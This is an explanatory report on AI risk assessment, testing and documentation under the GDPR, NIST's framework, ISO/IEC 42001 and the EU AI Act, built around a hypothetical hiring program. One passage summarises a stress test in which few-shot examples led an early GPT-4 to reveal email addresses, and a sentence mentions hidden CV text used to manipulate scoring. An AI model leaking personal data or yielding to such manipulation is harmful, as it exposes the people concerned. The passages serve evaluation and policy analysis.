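# Risk assessment, testing and documentation requirements in AI governance frameworks

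## What risk assessment, testing and documentation are, and who requires them

Governance frameworks for artificial intelligence (AI) include laws passed by parliaments and standards recommended by standards bodies. Most of them call for an organisation that builds or uses an AI system to assess its risks, test how it behaves, and document both.

A piece of hiring software shows what each technique produces. Suppose an employer wants to buy a program that reads job applications and scores every applicant from 0 to 100, so that recruiters need only read the top fifth. Before anyone uses it, a few people from the personnel, legal and IT departments list what could go wrong, rate each harm from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, and multiply. That is a risk assessment, and part of it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

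| Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Safeguard | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women score lower than equally qualified men | 4 | 4 | 16 | Ignore career gaps; retest every quarter | 8 |
| The program misreads applications in unusual formats, including those from some disabled applicants | 3 | 4 | 12 | A recruiter reads every application the program cannot parse | 4 |
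| Recruiters follow the score without thinking | 4 | 3 | 12 | Recruiters check a random sample of low scorers | 6 |
| Applicants' personal data leak | 2 | 4 | 8 | Delete the data after six months | 4 |

The last column shows the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Someone still has to decide whether a residual risk of 8 is acceptable.

Testing produces measurements. The employer runs 2,000 old applications through the program, half from men and half from women, and finds that 240 men and 160 women make the top fifth. The selection rate is therefore 16% for women and 24% for men, a ratio of two thirds. The team can put this result in the first row of the table instead of a guess, but it doesn't settle whether the program is unfair, since the men in the sample may have had more experience.

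Documentation is the file that holds all this. It contains the developer's description of the training data, the program version, the table, the test results with a date and a name on them, and the signature of whoever decided to go ahead. If a rejected applicant complains two years later, an investigator will have little else to work from.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

A risk is a possible harm, described by how likely it is and how severe it would be. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the law professor Kaminski (2023) sets out the mathematical version, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the measurable loss it would cause. The scores in the table imitate that formula, but the severity scores don't measure loss in any unit. A severity of 4 does not mean twice the loss of a 2, and a rare disaster (1 × 5) gets the same score as a constant nuisance (5 × 1).

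Risk also differs from harm in the ordinary legal sense. A woman whom the program wrongly rejected has already been harmed as an individual. A risk concerns future harm, and analysts usually measure it across a population, so her case appears in the assessment as part of a rate. Kaminski notes that assessments therefore tend to favor harms that are easy to count over those that aren't, and to overlook people who differ from the assumed average (typically an adult white man).

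An impact assessment is a risk assessment that focuses on the people a system affects, usually recorded in a set form. For a hiring system, it would put the effects on applicants first, whereas an employer's ordinary risk register might start with the chance of a lawsuit. A conformity assessment, despite the similar name, is the EU procedure by which a company shows, before selling a product, that it meets a list of legal requirements.

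Testing, also called "evaluation" for AI models, means running a system under chosen conditions and measuring what it does. Some qualities are easier to test than others. Kaminski describes an early draft in which staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separated technical qualities from social ones. Standard measures exist for accuracy, reliability (whether a model gives consistent results) and robustness (whether it copes with uncontrolled variations). For privacy or fairness, people first have to argue about what the term covers.

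A test can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that US health systems and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical need. According to Kaminski, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software rated them as lower-risk, which cut the number of Black patients it picked by more than half. A test of how well the software predicted costs could easily have missed this problem.

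An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone independent of it. A developer's tests of its own model are therefore not an audit, however thorough they are. The auditor may run tests, or may only check that the company ran some and kept the results.

Some documentation stays inside the company, some goes to a regulator, and some goes to the public. A rule that a company must "document" its risks may require only internal records.

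### Where the techniques came from

Risk assessment, testing and documentation are all older than AI regulation. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before a major project starts, and to publish it for comment. Publicity is a large part of the Act's purpose, but critics have long complained that it is also nearly the Act's only effect, because an agency may go ahead with a damaging project once it has properly described the damage.

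Testing before sale has a separate history in product safety. Kaminski gives the early example of the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958. It barred food additives that research showed might cause cancer, regardless of dose or benefit. Later laws were less absolute. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to make a case that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before it could demand tests, which was possible only if someone could already estimate the risk.

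Privacy regulators adapted the impact assessment to personal data, and the EU made it a legal duty in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Documentation of AI models came more recently, from machine-learning research. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the "model card", a short sheet published with a trained model that lists the model's intended uses, known limits and test results broken down by group.

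This mixed ancestry causes misunderstandings. Kaminski finds three views of what impact assessments in AI rules are for: informing the public, as the environmental statement does; standing in for a licence, with a regulator in the background; and helping a company manage itself. A campaigner who asks why an employer hasn't published its assessment expects it to inform the public. The employer may see the same document as an internal management tool, and fear that staff would write less candidly if outsiders could read it.

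### The GDPR's data protection impact assessment

The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) already applies to many AI systems and has been enforced for several years. Its legal basis is Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), which has applied since May 2018. Under the previous directive, of 1995, companies notified regulators of most data processing, and regulators checked the risky kinds in advance. The GDPR replaced this with self-assessment, in which a company has to "show its homework" (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*) instead of asking permission.

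The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For the hiring program that would normally be the employer, even though the developer knows far more about how the program works. Any processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms requires a DPIA. Article 35 names three cases in particular:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
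- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health data, or of criminal records;
- large-scale systematic monitoring of public places.

Automated shortlisting fits the first of these well. For other cases, EU regulators published nine warning signs in 2017, including scoring people, combining datasets, using innovative technology and handling data about vulnerable people such as employees. Rijo explains that two signs usually make a DPIA necessary, and one can be enough.

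The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment to contain at least four things: a description of the processing and its purposes, a judgement of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to the people concerned, and the measures planned against those risks. An employer that plans to score job applicants, for example, should ask whether it needs to score them at all, or could use a less intrusive method, before it starts rating harms. It must also consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and "where appropriate" seek the views of the people affected.

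If the risk is still high after safeguards, the employer must consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and can use its other powers, including a ban. The employer rates the remaining risk itself, which weakens the requirement. If it rates the risk as moderate, it does not have to consult the authority, which may never see the assessment.

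Regulators can still check afterwards, and can fine an organisation that failed to carry out a required DPIA up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Spain's data protection agency fined the airport operator Aena €10 million for introducing facial recognition at boarding without the required assessment, according to Spain in English's *Aena to challenge €10 million facial-recognition fine from Spain's data watchdog* (2025). Aena called the fine disproportionate and said it would go to court. It also pointed out that no data had leaked, but the duty to assess doesn't depend on a leak. The agency also kept the system suspended until Aena completes a lawful DPIA, as reported in The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025). The suspension may matter more than the fine to an operator that wants to use the technology.

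An organisation that has done an assessment can still be fined if the assessment is poor. The same agency fined FC Barcelona €500,000 over biometric data from roughly 143,000 club members, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*. The club had done an assessment that rated 14 of 17 risks as low, the article reports, but the agency found that it fell short of what Article 35 requires.

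The rules may soon loosen, because the European Commission has proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify EU digital law, including the GDPR. The campaign group EDRi (2026) warned that wider exemptions from DPIAs, and more reliance on lists of exempt processing, could weaken prevention and leave still more of the judgement to companies. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their position on 21 October. The EU institutions will negotiate with each other next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

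### A document or a process

Kaminski distinguishes two meanings of "impact assessment". One is a document that an organisation finishes before it uses a system. Canada's rules for government algorithms take this approach, as did a bill proposed in Washington State in 2021, which would have required the state's chief information officer to approve an agency's written report. The other is a continuing cycle in which an organisation assesses risks, reduces them, records what it did, monitors the results and starts again. She puts the GDPR and NIST's framework in this group.

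The difference between a finished assessment and a continuing process matters as soon as a system changes. Suppose the developer of the hiring program retrains it each spring on the past year's applications. An assessment finished in January is then out of date by May. A continuing process should catch the change, but only if someone keeps it going. A finished document provides a definite moment at which a person can refuse, and a text that outsiders can read and dispute. Consulting the public every time a model changed would be very expensive.

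In practice the DPIA is partly an ongoing process and partly a finished document. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, calls it a process in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), where it announced an optional standard form. The form, *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), has a version log, a box for existing processing whose risks have changed, and separate sections for the risk before and after extra safeguards, with an action plan between them. It also has a completion date and a space for a responsible official's approval, which a busy company might treat as the end of the assessment. The GDPR requires a review "where necessary", at least when the risk changes, but the company is usually the first to judge whether it has changed.

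### What makes a requirement binding

A requirement is binding when a law imposes it and someone can enforce it. Statutes such as the GDPR meet both conditions, while other governance frameworks meet them partly or not at all.

A code of practice can make it easier for companies that follow it to show that they comply with a statute, even if the code is voluntary. Under the GDPR, authorities and companies must take compliance with an approved code into "due account" when they assess the impact of processing. EU product law goes further and gives those who follow certain technical standards, called harmonised standards, a presumption of compliance.

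There is no legal penalty for ignoring a voluntary standard. Kaminski describes NIST's framework as plain self-regulation. Such a standard can still gain legal effect, for instance when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a statute.

Governments also write rules for their own use of AI. The Washington bill would have covered the systems that state agencies buy, build or use, but would not have applied to private employers. Such rules would still affect developers that sell to the state, because agencies need information from them to complete the paperwork.

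A binding rule can require an organisation to assess a risk and still leave it free to accept that risk. The standard example is the US environmental impact statement, and an AI law could likewise require thorough documentation without requiring the risk to be reduced. The GDPR falls somewhere between requiring only an assessment and requiring an acceptable result, because an authority that finds the risks poorly controlled can stop the processing.

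### Before use, during assessment and after release

Assessment, testing and documentation are only part of what regulators can do about dangerous technology. Kaminski sorts the tools into three groups:

- **Precaution** keeps a technology out of use until someone has shown it to be safe enough. It includes bans, licences and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision with some protection from penalties.
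- **Risk assessment and mitigation** starts from the expectation that the technology will go into use, and obliges developers, or less often users, to find and reduce its risks.
- **Post-market measures** apply once a product is in use. Examples are monitoring, periodic re-evaluation, licences that a regulator can revoke, and modes in which a system fails safely.

Risk assessment, testing and documentation belong mostly to the middle group, where she finds that AI rules are also concentrated. She acknowledges that the boundaries between the groups are loose. For example, a drug company tests its product to obtain a licence, so testing can be a precaution, and a log of incidents after release is documentation used for monitoring.

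A precautionary rule might forbid automated shortlisting, or require the developer of the hiring program to get a licence before selling it. A post-market rule might require the employer to report complaints, and switch the program off if the gap between men and women exceeds a set figure. If only the table, the test and the file are required, the employer can go ahead as soon as it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

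## The voluntary standards of NIST and ISO

The employer in the hiring example cut the risk that women score lower from 16 to 8, and then had to decide whether 8 was acceptable. Two voluntary standards give companies a routine for making such decisions: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both explain in detail how to reach the decision but leave the acceptable number to the company.

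### One system through NIST's framework

In 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI may follow it, but NIST does not certify those that do.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) contains 72 short statements of what an organisation should have in place, sorted under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. One is that the organisation has documented its test sets and metrics. Each organisation may choose only the statements that suit it and decide how to fulfil them.

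Govern concerns the organisation as a whole. The employer decides who is responsible for AI risks, makes senior executives answerable for the decisions, and sets dates for reviews. It also draws up an inventory of its AI systems, including the hiring program, because nobody can assess a program they don't know about, such as one a recruiter signed up for without telling the IT department. Since the hiring program comes from an outside developer, the employer also plans what to do if it fails.

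Under Map, the employer describes what the program is for, who will use it and the limits of its knowledge. It then estimates the likelihood and size of each effect, good or bad, from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and the views of people outside the team. This produces the risk table from the hiring example. The employer also records its risk tolerance, or how much risk it will accept to reach its goals. For example, it might decide that no risk may score above 6 after safeguards. By this point it should know enough to make a first decision on whether to use the program.

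Testing falls under Measure, including the trial with 2,000 old applications, which produces a test report that names the data, the metrics and the results. NIST recommends testing under conditions close to real use, both before the program goes live and regularly afterwards, and involving people who didn't build it. The employer should also list the risks it can't measure, such as the possibility that good candidates stop applying once they hear that software reads the applications. Without this list, a reader of the report could assume that the program had passed tests that were never run.

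In the Manage function, the employer decides whether to reduce each serious risk, transfer it (to an insurer, say), avoid it or accept it. The risk to women is 8, above the tolerance of 6, so the employer needs another safeguard or another program. NIST also suggests comparing the system with alternatives that don't use AI, which here might mean hiring two more recruiters. The employer then documents its decision, lists the residual risks for those who buy or use the system, and writes a plan for monitoring, appeals, incidents and switching the program off.

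### Revision and profiles

NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a note now above the original text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). One group of statements under Govern deals with diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce, so NIST will presumably delete or rewrite it. It is less clear whether NIST will change the statement about testing for fairness and bias, which doesn't use any of the listed terms. That depends largely on how broadly NIST reads the instruction.

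NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 covers systems that produce content such as text and images. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions in it. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. A separate draft on AI and cybersecurity extends NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework. KPMG explains that NIST intends companies to use this draft alongside the AI framework.

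### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO uses "management system" to mean the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation runs some part of its work. It already had management system standards for quality (ISO 9001) and, with the IEC, for information security (ISO/IEC 27001). ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same structure to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) is an identical national edition.

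NIST's users can pick and choose, but a company that claims to conform to 42001 must meet all its main clauses. The developer of the hiring program would have to:

- decide which parts of its business the management system covers, and write that scope down;
- have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities;
- set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones;
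- assess risks against those criteria, and also assess the effects on individuals, groups and society, including the effects of foreseeable misuse;
- choose safeguards, and justify what it includes and leaves out in a "statement of applicability";
- get designated managers to approve the plan and accept the residual risk;
- repeat the assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes, conduct internal audits, and correct failures.

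"Audit" has a looser meaning here than in the earlier definition. A company's own staff may carry out an internal audit, but the company must ensure that they are objective and impartial.

The provisions on testing are in an annex of 38 reference safeguards, or "controls". One control is to define and document how the company will verify and validate its systems. The accompanying guidance suggests setting acceptable error rates and conditions for release, but the company chooses the rates. If a system doesn't meet them, the guidance is to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which doesn't rule out release. A company may also leave out a control if it can justify doing so. A developer would have trouble persuading an auditor that it needn't test its own product, but an employer that only buys software might have a better case.

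### What the certificate covers

A company can follow ISO 42001 without telling anyone. If it wants a certificate, it hires an outside certification body to check its management system against the standard. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

The certificate applies to the organisation, or to the part of it within the chosen scope. The developer could include the team behind its hiring program and leave out another that makes employee-monitoring software. A buyer therefore has to check the scope as well as the certificate.

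The certificate doesn't show that the hiring program is safe or fair. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify how accurate a system must be or how far selection rates for men and women may differ, so the auditor can compare the program only with the developer's own criteria. The auditor may well read the program's test report, but only as a sample of how the developer works. If the report accurately records that one sex is selected at two thirds the rate of the other, and the responsible manager has accepted that result under the developer's criteria, the process has worked as the standard requires.

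Certifying the process is practical because a certificate for the program itself would go out of date with each spring's retraining, while a certified process should produce a new assessment each time. The drawback is that the developer can release a bad version a month after the auditor leaves and still hold a valid certificate. Bodies that certify products work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, although ISO/IEC (2025) allows schemes that use both kinds of certification.

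### The supporting standards

Three further standards add detail to parts of 42001. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, adapted from ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard. 42001 calls for a risk assessment process, and 23894 explains how to run one. It gives more detail on sources of AI risk, such as poor training data or a setting too varied to test fully, and on how to analyse consequences for the company and for other people together.

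ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on when to do impact assessments, what to write down and how to connect them with the rest of a company's risk management. ISO/IEC (2025) recommends assessments throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release.

Research on what such a document should contain started before 42005 came out. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues developed a form based on NIST's framework, 42001 and the EU AI Act, with the help of 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts at a large technology company. They filled it in for a real system that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings to improve the meetings. Thirteen reviewers then gave the form average marks of about 4 out of 5 for completeness, breadth and adaptability, and found it more complete than a conventional report.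 Eight of the thirteen worked at the same company, and the study measured what reviewers thought of the report, not whether employees fared any better.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. It covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, audit length, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate (ISO/IEC, 2025). Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 had begun before these rules existed. BSI, the British standards body, said the new standard would protect against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells both standards and certification, so it has a commercial interest in distinguishing checked providers from unchecked ones. But the worry is reasonable, because an auditor who knows information security well may still not notice that a test set contains hardly any older applicants.

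### How voluntary standards gain force

Customers are the most direct source of pressure. A large employer can make a 42001 certificate a contractual condition of buying the hiring program, and a developer that then loses the certificate may lose the customer. The standard's guidance says that a company should obtain adequate documentation from its AI suppliers and require them to correct systems that don't perform as intended. An employer that adopts 42001 will therefore pass some of the standard's demands on to the developer, which may pass them on to whoever supplied its model.

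Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat NIST's framework as an expected baseline. Developers that want public contracts may therefore have a strong reason to follow it, even though NIST describes it as voluntary.

A legislature can also reward companies for following a standard by giving them a defence in court. Colorado's original AI law recognised both NIST's framework and ISO 42001 as grounds for such a defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, provides a similar defence, though it is narrower than it first appears.

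The Texas law prohibits a short list of practices, including developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways: through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. The internal review, unlike the other three, counts only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

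A company that finds the problem in a test can use the defence without following any framework, but adopting the whole NIST profile isn't enough under this clause unless the company also discovers the violation. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably count as a recognised framework, but the law doesn't name it, so a court might have to decide. Because the law refers to the profile's most recent version, NIST can change what Texas companies must do to qualify, without any vote in Texas.

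The defence also matters less because the prohibitions are narrow. Under the Texas law, unequal results alone don't prove intent to discriminate, so the gap between 16% and 24% in the hiring test wouldn't by itself be a violation, though it might still be a problem under other laws. Private individuals can't sue under the Texas law, and the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A violation that can't be fixed carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

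The records may be more useful to a company in practice than the defence. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask for the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations, and the monitoring and safeguards in place. A company that has worked through Map, Measure and Manage will have most of this on file.

For companies that sell in the EU, Dhiman warns against treating a voluntary certificate as a substitute for legal conformity.

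### No set level of acceptable risk

Critics can object that a company could follow either standard in full and still use a harmful system. A second employer might buy the same hiring program, run the same test and get the same residual risk of 8 for women, but have set its tolerance at 10. It could go ahead where the first employer has to change something, even though both have followed NIST's framework and could get a 42001 certificate. Women who apply to the second employer would bear a risk that the first considered too high, without anyone having to consult them.

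According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the AI Risk Management Framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no guidelines exist. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify them. A company could raise its limit from 6 to 10 after seeing the test results. An alert auditor would ask why, but a well-written explanation might satisfy the standard.

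Companies also have discretion over which tests to run. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, argue that frameworks name risks such as unfairness or leaks of personal data but give little guidance on how to measure them. They illustrate this with published test results for an early version of GPT-4. The testers placed people's email addresses in the model's input, then tried to get it to reveal them. With no example to imitate, the model revealed none, so a company that ran only this test could truthfully report a leak rate of zero. When the testers first showed it one example of a model giving an address away, it revealed addresses in 51% of trials, and with three examples it did so in 84%.

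Galdon Clavell and colleagues propose fixed thresholds that give the worst severity rating to a leak rate of 60% or more in this kind of test. They call these numbers a first attempt. They work for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems and does not publish most of its other thresholds. Their proposal would make results easier to compare, but a private firm would still decide how much leakage is too much.

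Both standards do set some limits on the risks a company can accept. NIST recommends stopping development and deployment when severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present. It also expects companies to follow any limits set by law or sector rules, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires a commitment to meet applicable requirements. An employer that knowingly breaks discrimination law can't fairly claim to have followed either standard. But these limits help most in extreme cases or where the law already provides an answer. In other cases, the company judges whether its own risk is acceptable.

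NIST replies that acceptable risk depends on the context. Its framework is for every sector, and ISO 42001 includes health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy among its examples of sectors. An error rate of 5% might be fine for a program that sorts holiday photos but disastrous for one that calculates drug doses. A single limit for both would be either too loose to be useful or so strict that nobody would adopt the standard. Limits written in 2023 would also have become outdated.

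This is a good reason to leave numerical limits out of a general standard, but a weaker reason to let each company choose its own, because a regulator or a sector standard could set separate limits for hiring software or medical devices. ISO/IEC 42001 is designed for use with sector standards, including the one for medical devices. NIST concedes that where people can't yet agree on a risk tolerance, a risk management framework may not be readily applicable.

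General standards could also let a company choose its own risk tolerance but require it to set the limit before it sees any test results, consult the people who bear the risk, or publish the limit. NIST recommends documenting the tolerance and encourages outside consultation, and ISO 42001 requires a company to maintain its risk criteria. Neither requires publication, so a rejected applicant usually can't find out whether the employer's limit was 6 or 10.

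## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Companies can choose whether to follow the NIST and ISO standards, but the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, makes risk assessment, testing and documentation legal duties. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the program and sells it under its own name. The employer that uses the program is a deployer and has fewer duties.

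The Act bans a few practices and has separate rules for general-purpose models, but most of its detail concerns "high-risk" systems. Stand-alone systems are high-risk if they are meant for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing or border control. Other systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people, so the developer of a program that scores job applications couldn't use the exemption.

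The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Judging the risk acceptable

The developer must manage risks for as long as the program is on the market or in use. The European Commission's *Article 9*, a page of its online edition of the Act, lists four steps:

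1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the program as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that show up in data collected after sale.
4. Adopt measures against the risks.

Lower scores for women belong under the first step. The second step would cover the risk that recruiters follow the score without thinking, even if the instructions tell them not to.

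After these measures, the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not say who judges or what level is acceptable, but the provider runs the process and so makes the judgement. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, points out that a provider may not sell the system if it finds the risk unacceptable.

So the developer, like the employers in the previous section, sets its own limit, but the Act restricts that choice more than the voluntary standards do. The developer must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". If it could narrow the gap between men and women by ignoring career breaks, it can't just warn about the gap in the manual. It must also consider whether the program is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. VDE finds no order of priority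 among the measures in Article 9, but the wording seems to imply one, since it reserves mitigation for risks that the developer cannot eliminate. The draft European standard on AI risk management, EN 18228, explicitly puts safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training.

Read literally, "technically feasible" could require a developer to spend any amount on a tiny improvement. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable residual risk to proportionality and to the safety-law principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On that reading, the developer could stop when a further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Someone at the company that would pay for the reduction still has to decide how much a fairer chance for applicants is worth.

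*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argued that judgements about which risks are acceptable need detailed guidance or involvement from regulators, and meaningful input from the people affected. The final version of Article 9 doesn't require the developer of a hiring system to consult job applicants.

Article 9 also leaves out some risks, because providers only have to address those they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, if most large employers in a city buy the same program to score applicants, someone who scores badly at one will score badly at all of them. No single developer can do much about that through design, so the risk probably falls outside Article 9.

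The estimates themselves may be poor. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the available methods remain theoretical or specific to one field, and have not been thoroughly tested in different kinds of organisation. A developer can therefore follow a respectable method and still get the likelihoods badly wrong.

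### Thresholds before tests

The developer must test the program before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. The Act doesn't define "probabilistic thresholds", but one might require women's selection rate to be at least 0.9 times men's, with a stated level of statistical confidence.

In the earlier trial, women's selection rate was 0.67 times men's. With only 2,000 applications in the sample, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.80 (the 95% confidence interval). The program clearly fails a threshold of 0.9, but it would have passed if the developer had chosen 0.5 beforehand.

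Because the developer must set the threshold before testing, it can't adjust the threshold to fit the results, as it could under ISO 42001, but it can still choose a low one. The threshold must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator has grounds to challenge 0.5, but the developer can't tell from that wording whether 0.8 is enough.

The rules on performance are similarly open-ended. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metric used in the instructions for use, so an employer can compare two products if both providers used the same metric. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

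Article 15 is more specific about feedback loops and deliberate manipulation, two problems that a hiring program could easily have. If the program keeps learning from recruiters' decisions, and recruiters mostly follow its scores, it will learn from its own earlier mistakes. Providers of systems that continue to learn after sale must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. An applicant might also manipulate the program by hiding text in a CV to raise the score. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent and detect such inputs.

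Some fairness tests need sensitive data. To find out whether disabled applicants score lower, the developer has to know which applicants are disabled, and the GDPR generally forbids processing health data. The 2026 amendment lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex isn't one of the GDPR's special categories, so comparing men and women doesn't depend on this exception.

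### The technical file

The developer must write its technical documentation before selling the program and keep it up to date, under the European Commission's *Article 11*. The European Commission's *Annex IV* gives nine headings. For the hiring program, the file might look like this:

| Heading | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| General description | What the program is for, its version, the software it works with, and the instructions for recruiters |
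| Design and development | Where the past applications came from, how staff cleaned and labelled them, what the score optimises for, and the test reports |
| Functioning and control | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and how recruiters can overrule a score |
| Choice of metrics | Why a ratio of selection rates suits this program |
| Risk management | The risk table, the measures taken, and the reasons for accepting what remains |
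| Changes | What each spring's retraining altered |
| Standards | The harmonised standards followed, or a detailed account of what the developer did instead |
| Declaration | A copy of the signed statement that the program meets the Act's requirements |
| Monitoring after sale | The plan for collecting and reviewing evidence from employers |

The developer's file must contain every test report, dated and signed by someone responsible, so a developer that tests six versions of a threshold and includes only the most favourable result has an incomplete file. The developer must also write down what the system is designed to optimise for. Under this rule, the makers of the health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have had to write "cost", which might have prompted someone to question the choice.

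A developer may build a high-risk system on another company's language model and know little about how that model was trained. The Act therefore requires a written agreement between the developer and the supplier, setting out the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

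The technical file is for authorities and outside assessors. Employers get the instructions for use, and the public gets an entry in an EU database. A rejected job applicant has no general right to read the risk table.

A high-risk system must also record events automatically. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, these logs help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The Act gives no fixed list of events to record for most systems, but it does give one for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

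The developer also needs a written quality management system covering all of this work. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen elements, including testing, data management, record-keeping, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers. Much of this overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but a 42001 management system serves the company's own objectives, while the Article 17 system is meant to ensure compliance with the Act.

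Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file, the quality management documents and the declaration for ten years after it puts the system on the market. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes that employers must keep logs under their control for at least six months. The same minimum applies to providers. An applicant who complains after two years may find that the provider still has the technical file but the record of her score is gone, unless another law required the employer to keep it.

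### The assessment that some deployers owe

The developer can't know everything about how a customer will use the program. A city council, for example, might use it on 20,000 job applicants a year and give recruiters thirty seconds per application. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use.

The duty to do an assessment applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for nearly all the uses in Annex III. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6* explains that critical infrastructure is exempt, and that banks and insurers must also do an assessment when they use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The council must do one for the hiring program. An ordinary private employer that buys the same program does not have to, although its applicants face the same risks. It will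 usually have to do a data protection impact assessment, and it must inform workers' representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* sets out.

In its assessment, the council describes how and how often it will use the program, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what the council will do if that harm occurs. It then notifies the authority of the results and updates the assessment when circumstances change. Unlike Article 9, Article 27 does not require the residual risk to be acceptable.

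The 2026 amendment reduces duplication by letting deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy the relevant part, for any point it already covers. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, must also produce a questionnaire to simplify the task.

### Who checks before sale

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. The procedure depends on the type of system, as the European Commission's *Article 43* lays down:

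- **Hiring, education, credit, policing, migration, justice and critical infrastructure.** The provider checks itself.
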